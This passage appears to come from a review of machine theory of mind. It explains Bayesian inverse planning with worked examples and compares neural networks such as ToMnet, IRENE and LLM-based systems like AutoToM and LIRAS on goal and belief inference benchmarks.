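These films are easier than BIB in one way, because the figures are recognisable and a model can draw on what it has learned about girls and dogs, whereas it can interpret BIB's shapes only from their movements. They are harder in another, because the observer sees the figure choose only once, and a single choice is weak evidence of a preference. A quarter of the adults gave the wrong answer.

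Broader comparisons suggest that such models still differ most from people on video. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, gave 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including social reasoning, to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, and measured how closely their answers matched those of human participants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best models reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Two halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.92 on video. Larger and more recent models came closer to people, but the improvement was much slower than on tests of mathematics and programming. The scale measures agreement with human judgements, many of which have no right answer, so a model can score low without misreading the scene.

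## Inferring a goal by reasoning backwards from a planner

A planner starts with a goal and finds actions that would reach it efficiently. Inverse planning works backwards from the actions to the goal. The Bayesian model that came close to adult performance on AGENT uses this approach, as does the one that nearly solves BIB. Inverse planning assumes from the start that agents head for objects by short routes, which the neural networks had to learn from thousands of films.

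### From goals to actions and back

An inverse-planning program goes through four steps:

1. It lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, it computes a value Q(s, a) for every action a that the agent could take in its situation s. This value is minus the total cost of taking that action and then following the cheapest route to the goal.
3. It turns the values into a policy that makes cheaper actions more probable: π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)). Dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1.
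4. When the agent acts, it multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of that action under that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This posterior becomes the prior for the next action.

The efficiency parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks the most efficient route. At 0, every action is equally probable whatever the goal, so watching the agent reveals nothing about its goal. At high values, the agent almost never deviates from the most efficient route. At intermediate values, it makes small detours fairly often and large ones rarely.

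Suppose an agent stands midway between objects A and B, five steps from each, and can only step towards one or the other. Let β be 1. If the agent wants A, the trip takes five steps if it starts towards A and seven if it starts towards B, because it has to come back. The probability of a step towards A is therefore e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or 0.88. If the agent wants B, the same step has a probability of 0.12. So if the agent steps towards A, an observer who had thought both goals equally likely should put the probability that it wants A at 0.88.

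An observer who has watched the agent before should be slower to change its mind. Suppose the agent chose B in all eight earlier trials, and the observer began by treating every frequency of choosing B as equally likely. The probability that the agent wants B again is then (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. One step towards A raises the probability of A from 0.1 to only 0.45, and a second step raises it to 0.86.

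| What the observer saw earlier | Probability of A before the agent moves | After one step towards A | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Eight choices of B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

These figures depend heavily on β. With β at 0.2, an agent whose goal is A steps towards it with a probability of only 0.60, so each step is weak evidence. After the eight choices of B, the observer would give A a probability of only 0.45 even once the agent had walked all five steps to it.

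### Where the method comes from

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people understand actions in this way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they compared the idea with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 16 adults watched a film of a circle moving through a maze with three marked goals. The film paused partway, and the adults rated how likely each goal was.

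In two films, a circle moved around a wall in the same way, but people judged its goal differently depending on whether the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, the shortest routes to goals A and B both went around it, so people could not yet tell which goal the circle was heading for. When the wall had a gap, going around it meant passing up a shortcut to B, and people rated B much less likely. A program that tracked only the circle's movement would have missed this difference.

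Baker and colleagues also asked how people interpret behaviour that no single shortest path explains, such as a woman walking down a street, stopping, and running back the way she came. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand. The researchers built a model for each explanation. The first has one fixed goal and can account for odd movements only with a low β. The second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a subgoal before the final one. The second model matched people's ratings best in this experiment.

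Computer scientists had worked on much the same problem for decades, calling it plan recognition. Early programs used logic to check whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a known plan. Later programs used probabilities, but the likelihood of each action under each goal had to come from the designers or from a large set of recordings. Inverse planning computes these probabilities by assuming that the agent acts efficiently, so it can also handle a maze that nobody has walked through before.

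Much of the work on plan recognition now makes the same assumption. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes a 2010 formulation in which actions count as evidence for a goal if they fit a nearly optimal plan for it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses ordinary planning software and suggests the same exponential formula for converting a plan's rationality into a probability.

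Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is closely related to inverse planning. It tries to recover an agent's whole reward function, which can assign a different number to every situation, whereas basic inverse planning picks from a list of goals. A goal is a simple reward function that penalises each step until the agent arrives. Inverse reinforcement learning can also describe preferences that no single destination captures, but it has to infer more from the same behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, criticise such methods as data-hungry and brittle because they try to learn what an agent would do in every possible state.

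### Learning what a particular agent is like

BIB requires an observer to learn about an agent from eight familiarisation trials and then judge a ninth. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-level model for this task. The lower level covers a single trial, in which the agent has one goal and follows a policy. The upper level covers the agent's preferences among objects and its efficiency, which stay the same from trial to trial.

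As in the worked example, the model starts with every preference equally likely. Its prior over efficiency weakly favours efficient agents and allows five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. After each trial, the model updates its beliefs about both. In the two-object example, five direct steps are about five times as probable with β at 0.8 as with β at 0.2, so a few straight paths are enough for the model to infer that an agent is efficient. When a new agent appears, the model starts again from the priors, as the multiple-agents task requires.

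Using preferences alone, the model would infer the wrong goal when walls surround the preferred object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume the agent knows which objects it can reach, so the model removes unreachable objects from the possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the agent wants a heart with probability 0.9 and a disc with probability 0.1, and walls enclose the heart, the disc's probability becomes 1.

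The model measures surprise at the ninth trial in three ways:

- **A change in the inferred goal.** This is the largest shift in the goal probabilities during the trial. If the agent in the worked example walks all the way to A after eight choices of B, the shift is about 0.9. If it walks to B, the shift is 0.1.
- **A change in the inferred efficiency.** A detour by an agent that has always moved directly forces the model to revise β. The same detour by an agent that has always wandered does not.
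- **An observation that nothing explains.** The model checks whether any movement was improbable under every goal and every value of β that it considers.

A formula turns each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the three ratings, so one strong surprise is enough to make an ending implausible. The published formula and weights have mismatched signs. If the sign is set so that surprise lowers the rating, the rating from the goal measure alone is about 0.01 for the walk to A and about 0.99 for the walk to B.

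| BIB task | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Best of the three neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7% | 48.3% |
| Multiple agents | 99.2% | 50.3% |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | 81.6% |
| Efficiency: familiar path | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6% | 73.8% |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 97.0% | 78.2% |
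| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7% | 62.9% |

The model's pairwise accuracy ranges from 94.9 to 99.7 per cent. The networks are slightly more accurate on the three tasks that can be solved from how agents usually move, but the model is far more accurate on the tasks that depend on what the particular agent did before.

The comparison favours the Bayesian model in two respects. First, its input was files listing the identity and position of every object and agent, while the video network had to work from pixels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant which first converted three-dimensional scenes into such descriptions did about as well on another version of BIB, but they give no figures. Second, they wrote the rules of the grid into the model, including what keys and locks do.

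Second, they tuned the surprise formula on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible endings, whereas BIB's training episodes contain none. The tuning affected only a handful of numbers, some of which they adjusted by hand. This tuning can't explain the whole gap, but it gave the model information that the networks lacked.

The model's success shows that a few assumptions about goals, preferences and efficiency are enough to do well on BIB. It leaves open whether infants, whose own results on BIB were mixed, use the same assumptions.

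### Adding what the agent believes

All of this assumes that the agent knows where everything is. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) did this for a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit a campus with only two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

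If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at once, and if he had liked Lebanese best, he would have stayed when he found it. The trip and the return both make sense if he likes Mexican best and thought the Mexican truck might be there. People drew the same conclusion, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the film.

The model reaches it with a longer version of Bayes' rule:

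P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | P, B₀) · P(P | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

The rightmost term is the observer's prior over the student's first belief B₀, his desires D and the real situation S. Moving left, the next term gives what he would see, P, from where he stands. The third gives his updated belief B₁, and the last gives the probability of his action A if he plans efficiently on that belief. Here the planner works from what the agent thinks is true, rather than from the true state of the world as in the basic method.

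In the first experiment, 16 adults rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, the viewers could not see the trucks and had to infer their locations from how the agent searched. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden trucks |
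|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made it worse at all three kinds of judgement, which suggests that people infer desires and beliefs together. In the first experiment, a simple rule based on the direction of movement did equally well on beliefs, which makes the model's result there less impressive. But the rule's weights had to be fitted to each experiment, and it did much worse when viewers had to locate the hidden trucks.

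The ratings came from adults, so they do not show that infants reason about beliefs in this way.

### Someone has to write down the world

Inverse planning can only consider goals on a predefined list and actions included in its planner. A designer can write these down for a grid with two objects, but for a kitchen they would have to specify what every object does, how much effort each action takes and everything a person might want there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the need to specify all this the main drawback of such models.

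Recent models often still depend on a planner specified in advance. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models when watching others is more useful than exploring alone. Its model uses a formal planning language, with β set to 0.5 and the cost of every movement and observation also fixed in advance.

Computing time is another problem. The observer needs a plan for each possible goal and, when objects are hidden, for each possible belief as well. In the experiment with hidden trucks, the observer had to consider 24 possible worlds, each combined with every belief the agent might start with. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can sometimes handle millions of states.

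A second agent multiplies the possibilities. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 possible goals, which gives 1,296 combinations for two agents, not counting differences in their relationship and physical strength. Its model, SIMPLE, therefore tests only a sample of the combinations.

### A strange goal or a bad plan?

The efficiency parameter β models mistakes as random, and as less likely the worse they are. Human mistakes often don't fit either assumption. For example, someone whose bus stop has moved may walk to the old one every morning for a week. A low β predicts scattered errors, so it explains this repeated error badly. A program whose list of possible goals includes the bench at the old stop may well wrongly infer that the person wants to sit there.

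Researchers can avoid irrational behaviour by choosing which scenes to study. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues created 78 scenarios and excluded five from the analysis because they did not fit a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but a robot in someone's home could not exclude the times when that person is confused.

A more flexible model of mistakes would help only up to a point, because behaviour alone does not show how much of it comes from a person's goals and how much from flaws in their planning. The policy formula contains only the product of β and Q, so an agent that cares twice as much about everything but is half as reliable behaves exactly the same. Reversing the sign of both also leaves the product unchanged, so an agent that wants to reach A and tends to choose well acts just like one that wants to avoid A and tends to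 choose what is worst by its own goals. An agent with no goals, only a fixed habit of making these movements, could also match them in every situation, so watching for longer cannot tell the three apart. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in general form in 2018 and showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

Working models get an answer by making assumptions that the data can't test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model attributes a needless detour to inefficiency, because only objects can be goals in its version of BIB. The 2009 model with subgoals could explain the same detour as a trip to a subgoal. Both explanations fit the movements, and they differ because the designers allowed agents different kinds of goals.

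Some of these assumptions are easy to defend. Few people systematically choose what is worst for them, and an observer who knows what people generally want can dismiss many odd explanations. People can also say what they were trying to do or correct themselves halfway, but speech and corrections are behaviour too, and using them as evidence means assuming that people report their goals more or less accurately. The problem therefore limits every method in this field, including neural networks trained on human behaviour. Inverse planning at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

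### Language models as model-builders

Since 2025, several groups have drawn on what large language models have learned about kitchens, bus stops and what people want from them to replace the parts of inverse planning that designers once wrote by hand.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for nearly every step. The model reads a story, suggests a few possible goals or beliefs, decides which variables matter, and estimates each probability in Bayes' rule. The program starts with the simplest set of variables and adds more only if the answer is too uncertain. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey nibbles them without her noticing, and she starts arranging a bouquet. The program has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first considers only the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and gives a probability of 0.50. This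 is too uncertain, so it adds her action and her goal. Arranging the flowers makes sense if she believes they are fresh.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, averaged 63.4 per cent when it answered directly. A version in which people specified the variables reached 82.7 per cent, so automating that choice lowered the score by only 1.8 percentage points. However, AutoToM contains no planner. Instead, the language model estimates how likely an action is under each hypothesis, and Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

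Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, kept the planner. In their system, LIRAS, a vision-language model reads the instructions and pictures and writes the rules of the world, the possible goals and the agent's movements as code. A conventional program then does the planning and applies Bayes' rule. They tested it on the food trucks, on an astronaut who crosses different terrains to collect packages, and on mazes in which a player needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. The table shows how well each system's answers correlated with people's.

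| What people judged | LIRAS | Same code, but the language model answers | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Keys: one key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Keys: a door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
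| Keys: a key is reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Keys: a key opens another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

In the middle column, the language model had the same description of the world as the planner, yet its answers were far less like people's. LIRAS's advantage therefore comes largely from the explicit calculation, at least with a model as small as the one it used, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

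In one maze, the player heads for a blue key in the top right. If each key works only once, gem B is the likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have fetched the nearer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the blue key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the language models still favoured B.

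o3 matched or beat LIRAS on several tasks even so. It came out in April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its weaker results say little about what a language model can now do without a planner. LIRAS has clear limits of its own. It reads pictures one grid cell at a time and needs to be told which actions are possible and how large the grid is. It also depends on rules that a person would take for granted, such as that people can't walk through buildings.

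An action is informative only in comparison with its alternatives, and in everyday scenes it is often unclear what those were. If two people bite from the same burrito, they may be close friends, or there may have been no knife. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to list and score the alternatives. It reads the story, lists what the pair might have done instead, and scores each option for how well it satisfies their desire, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A fixed inverse-planning model then weighs these scores. It counts discomfort against an option, but less so when the relationship is closer.

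Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, this model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at about 0.99. Averaging over many stories makes a correlation this high easier to reach, and the team fitted the model's weights to people's answers, though they always tested it on stories left out of the fitting. Versions that left out discomfort, or desire and effort, could not reproduce the pattern. The study is good evidence that a language model can supply the alternatives for short written stories, but it did not test whether one could do so from video.

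A separate line of work gives the planner a better model of bodies and objects. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) had people watch someone act on an arrangement of blocks and say which of two final arrangements the person intended, or judge the first action from the result. The paper's model, GenEA, correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly better than a standard robotics method that plans tasks and movements together.

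Jha and colleagues abandon the rational planner. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and that predicting it does not require knowing where the person is going. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed movements. Each program predicts one action at every step, with a small probability ε that the agent does something else. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give programs that better fit the past movements more weight in predicting the next action.

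This approach handles the man at the old bus stop more naturally, since a program can describe a repeated mistake as easily as a sensible plan. In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did, and better than AutoToM or a network trained to imitate the agents. The programs also worked in new layouts without being rewritten. ROTE did better than people at predicting mechanical routines, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down, but worse when the agent was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

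ROTE gains this flexibility by predicting what someone will do next without specifying their goal. A program can reproduce a person's route without including any information about why they took it.

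## Neural networks that learn to predict other agents

A neural network can learn to predict behaviour from recorded examples, without a list of goals or a planner. Its designers show it many agents acting in many situations and adjust it until its predictions match what the agents do next. They do not have to specify a model of the world, as they would for inverse planning. The method might also cope better with irrational human behaviour, which some researchers believe such networks learn implicitly, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023). However, nobody specifies what the network should represent, so an accurate prediction may come from inferring a goal or from some other regularity in the examples.

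### The three parts of ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced the best-known network of this kind. It is called ToMnet, and the first networks tested on BIB followed its design. ToMnet trains on many different agents and then has to predict new ones, so it must learn how to judge a stranger from a little evidence. It consists of three smaller networks:

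1. The character network reads the agent's past episodes one at a time, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The result, e_char, summarises what this agent is generally like.
2. The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with e_char. It produces a second summary, e_mental, of the agent's present state.
3. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current situation x, and estimates the agent's policy, π(a | x, e_char, e_mental). It can also predict which object the agent will take and which cells it will pass through.

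Training adjusts all three networks together to improve the predictions. Their names describe what the designers hoped each would do, but the basic training does not require the character network to store preferences or the mental-state network to store beliefs.

In Bayesian terms, ToMnet's general knowledge of agents serves as a prior, and e_char as a posterior for one agent. Unlike inverse planning, ToMnet does the computationally intensive work during training, so it can characterize a new agent quickly.

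### What it learned in grid worlds

Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents that had no goals. Each picked among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, regardless of its position. In one population, most agents nearly always repeated a single move, while in another their moves were much more varied. If an observer sees an agent move left once, the probability that it moves left again is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α) by Bayes' rule, where α describes the population. This is 0.96 for the first population, where α is 0.01, and 0.25 for the second, where α is 3. ToMnet came close to such ideal estimates without being given the formula, but it did worse on agents from a population it had not trained on.

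The next agents had goals. Each grid held four objects, and each agent placed its own fixed values on them, received a small penalty per step and took the best route. After watching one episode, ToMnet could predict where the agent would go on a new grid. The researchers then made the penalty fifty times larger for a fifth of the agents, so those agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent had crossed the grid for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from any starting point. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's predictions were less certain and mostly favoured objects close by. The 10-month-olds who watched a character jump barriers also judged what it wanted by the effort it made.

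Finally, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some saw the nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. It learned to tell the three types apart from behaviour alone. Once the researchers limited how much information e_char could hold, it also separated the agents without memory into two groups they had not known about, one that followed the walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

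### The false-belief test

In the classic Sally-Anne test, a child sees Sally put away a marble and Anne move it while Sally is out, then has to say where Sally will look for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for the grid. An agent passes the blue object it wants, but must go to a star before coming back for it. When it reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent sees only two cells in each direction. It becomes much less likely to turn back if the swap happens in view, but if the swap happens out of view, it heads back to where the blue object used to be.

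ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent had missed, but still predicted that the agent would return to the old place. Its predictions reflected the limits of the agent's sight less exactly, somewhat overestimating how much distant swaps affected agents. When the researchers mixed agents with different ranges of vision, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each could see.

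Swaps occurred in a tenth of ToMnet's training episodes, so it could have simply learned what agents do after a swap. To test this, the researchers trained another version without any swaps, and it produced the same pattern of predictions. They concluded that an observer can learn to allow for false beliefs just by watching competent agents that see only part of their world.

Another possible explanation for their result is that the network learned to predict an agent's next step from what is near the agent now and what it passed earlier. Its predictions would then stay the same after a distant swap, even if it kept no separate record of beliefs. Whether following such a rule amounts to understanding belief is partly a question of definition, but the rule would fail wherever agents learn about distant events, such as by being told.

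A broader objection is that ToMnet was tested on new individuals of familiar kinds, with the same design and training as those it had learned from, in mazes from the same generator. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the core experiments with a variant called ToMnet-N. The variant predicted movements accurately, but the paper attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10 per cent of which showed false-belief scenes. That explanation does not fit the version of ToMnet trained without swaps, but it leaves open how ToMnet would do with unfamiliar kinds of agents or worlds. On BIB, which Gandhi and colleagues designed to test such generalisation, networks of this design failed to learn preferences.

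### Predicting others by using oneself

In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues proposed that an agent could predict another player's actions with its own policy instead of a separate network. The policy is a network that chooses the agent's actions based on the situation, its own goal and a guess at the other player's goal. To predict the other player, the agent runs the same network with that player's position and guessed goal in place of its own. If the other player then does something else, the agent changes the guess to make the observed action more probable, but leaves the network unchanged. After several steps, the guess should settle on the other player's goal.

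This is close to inverse planning, with the agent's own policy in place of the planner. Psychologists call the corresponding account of human understanding simulation theory. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recommends simulation as a starting point for machines that meet someone they have no evidence about. The method reduces the training needed but works only to the extent that others resemble the agent. For example, a robot with cameras on all sides would wrongly expect a person to know what is behind them.

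### Newer networks on the infant benchmark

Two later networks improved on the original BIB scores. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a film to relate to each other. It predicts the agent's next position and the next frame using only the three patches of each frame that changed most. It has about 772,000 adjustable numbers, fewer than the two original networks whose sizes Hein and Diepold give, so greater size does not explain its better scores.

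Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, presented IRENE, which represents each frame as a graph. Every agent, object and wall is a point, and the links record spatial relations such as "next to". IRENE takes these items from data files that accompany the films, so, like the Bayesian model that nearly solves BIB, it doesn't have to find them in the images.

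| BIB task | Best of the original networks | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% |
| Multiple agents | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Efficiency: familiar path | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Efficiency: equal duration | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7% | 97.9% | 78.4% |
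| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 78.2% | 91.9% | 52.4% |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9% | 64.2% | 83.5% |

The video transformer was the first of these networks to predict, as infants do, that agents will follow an object to its new place. It was nearly as accurate after one familiarisation trial as after eight. One trial is enough in BIB, where agents always choose consistently, but such a network might also infer a lasting preference from a single chance choice.

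Hein and Diepold also found errors in the frames their network predicted that the scores don't reflect. In training, the key is always right beside the agent, and the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches its goal. The network learned this timing, and in the test it usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, even when the key was far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end, although nobody had used the key. With several agents, it sometimes drew the familiar agent where the new one should have been.

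Bortoletto and colleagues conclude from IRENE's score with multiple agents that it can attach a preference to a particular agent, yet it scores at chance on the preference task. It could have this ability and still fail that task, which makes it easier to mistake a preferred object for a preferred place. But its score with multiple agents could also come from larger errors with the familiar agent that have nothing to do with preferences.

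The team's own variations give some grounds for suspicion. A version that received only the directions between adjacent items scored 99.7 per cent on the irrational-agent test but only 32 and 38 per cent on the two simpler efficiency tests, where it usually rated the direct path as more surprising than the detour. This version is therefore very unlikely to have passed the harder irrational-agent test by predicting efficient action.

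In another variation, the researchers trained IRENE only on episodes in which one agent walks to one object. These episodes contained no keys or removable barriers, yet IRENE's average on the instrumental tasks rose from 71.5 to about 87 per cent. The key is irrelevant in two of those three tasks, so a network that has learned nothing about keys has an advantage. A high average on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a network understands tools.

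### Predicting a partner in a shared kitchen

Prediction is most useful when an observer has to act alongside the agent it is watching. Researchers often study this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They share a score, and lose time whenever they block each other or both do the same job.

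Micah Carroll and colleagues used the game in 2019 to compare two ways of training a cook. One was self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The other was practice with a network trained to imitate recordings of human players. Self-play agents scored very well with their copies but much worse with people. Agents trained with the imitation network did better with people than the self-play agents did.

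Self-play had produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it failed here because the task was cooperative. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that has learned to match a perfect opponent does at least as well against one that makes mistakes. This isn't guaranteed when agents cooperate. Two cooks can circle a counter clockwise or anticlockwise equally well, provided they both go the same way. Copies of one agent settle on a direction during training and never meet a partner who prefers the other. A person has no such fixed habit, so the agent keeps walking into them until they give way. The agents trained with the human model had met both directions and could lead or follow.

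These agents learned their policies by practising with a model that behaved roughly like a person, so they did not have to work out their partner's goals explicitly. Later work suggests that varied experience can replace the human model. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of each. It scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model that imitated humans, and people preferred playing with it. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues kept a single partner and instead varied the kitchens, using a program that could generate billions of layouts. Their agents also cooperated better with people than agents trained by competing methods.

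Some researchers still make the prediction explicit. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network uses observations of the partner to assign a probability to each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game provides the correct answers for training. A home robot would have no such answers, and someone would first have to write the list, as in inverse planning.

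The gap that Carroll and colleagues found has narrowed, but cooperation with unfamiliar partners was still an open problem in 2026. Most comparisons are between programs, and outperforming another program is a lower standard than working with a stranger as smoothly as another person would.

### Does predicting actions amount to representing goals?

Knowing what each agent wants makes it easier to predict many agents in many layouts, so training a network to predict behaviour could be enough to make it represent goals. ToMnet provides some evidence for this. In the experiment with four objects, the researchers restricted e_char to two numbers. Agents that wanted the same object ended up close together when plotted by these numbers, even when the network had been trained only to predict the next step and had not been told that agents have favourite objects.

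*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a network trained only on what one character believes about the world. It also did better than chance on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The test used the same scenes, however, so it shows generalisation to new questions but not to new situations.

Hein and Diepold examined their video transformer with probes, which are simple formulas for recovering a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes estimated the positions of the agent, its goal, the key and the lock, and were more accurate in deeper layers. Hein and Diepold take this as a sign that the network implicitly keeps track of goals and subgoals. The probes are limited evidence for this, because the goal is an object on the screen, and a network could encode its position without representing it as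 something the agent wants. The probes did especially well on keys and locks, which may be because the agent often stands at the lock while it waits for the barrier to open, so that the agent, key and lock are all in the same place.

A more basic problem is that a probe shows what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. Cuzzolin argues that systems which only predict trajectories cannot explain why someone acted. He also suggests that understanding mental states would help most in rare situations, where there are few earlier examples to match, but he considers it an open question how it could help. If he is right, the difference between predicting actions and representing goals should show up when conditions change.

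Treger and Ullman tested this with a still-picture version of the task they gave vision-language models, in which animate actors follow an object to its new place and inanimate ones return to the old place. They trained two networks, one of which also received a label for whether the actor was animate. With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100 per cent accuracy and the other about 80. After further training on actors that neither had seen before, the network with the label was again perfect, while the other reached only 65 per cent.

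This comparison is lopsided, because the label determines the answer. In a fairer later experiment, both networks saw extra frames showing whether the actor could move by itself. One network first learned to classify actors as animate or not, then used the result to predict where they would go. The other had to learn everything at once. The network that learned in stages was nearly perfect, while the other's accuracy rose from about 60 to 85 per cent as the researchers gave it more data. The first network still had an advantage, because in its first stage the researchers told it which actors were animate. The results show that a useful concept makes learning much easier, and that these networks did not readily discover the concept from prediction alone, though networks trained on far more data might.

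### Changing what the network thinks an agent wants

A direct way to test whether a network uses a representation is to change the representation and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built for this purpose. The simulated pedestrians in the study choose among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian picks a kind of activity according to its preferences, chooses a matching place it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly direct route. All the places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

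The network makes its prediction in three stages:

1. From ten of the pedestrian's earlier walks, it estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place.
2. It compares these with five recent walks to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are open. If someone has stopped going to a favourite café, they may think it has closed.
3. It predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current walk so far. It cannot look back at the earlier walks directly.

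Because of the last restriction, all the network's information about a pedestrian's history has to pass through the two estimates, and a researcher can edit either one. The simulator supplies the true preferences and beliefs during training, but in the test the network has to infer them only from walks. The table shows how often each system's best guess was right for new pedestrians whose combinations of false beliefs had not occurred in training.

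| System | Half the walk seen | Whole walk seen |
|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Current walk and history | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| The same, also trained to report preferences and beliefs | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Prediction must pass through preferences and beliefs | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Inverse planning with a suitable model of how pedestrians walk | 39.8% | 94.2% |

Requiring the prediction to go through the two estimates improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, so an interpretable design need not reduce accuracy. Inverse planning was only slightly better than the networks halfway through the walk but much better at the end. The networks average over all points of a walk and get no signal that it is over, so they often get the destination wrong even when the pedestrian has reached it.

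Editing the preferences worked well. When Doering and colleagues replaced them halfway through a walk with the preferences of someone who wanted a different kind of place, the predicted probability of that kind of place rose by an average of 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the replacement method.

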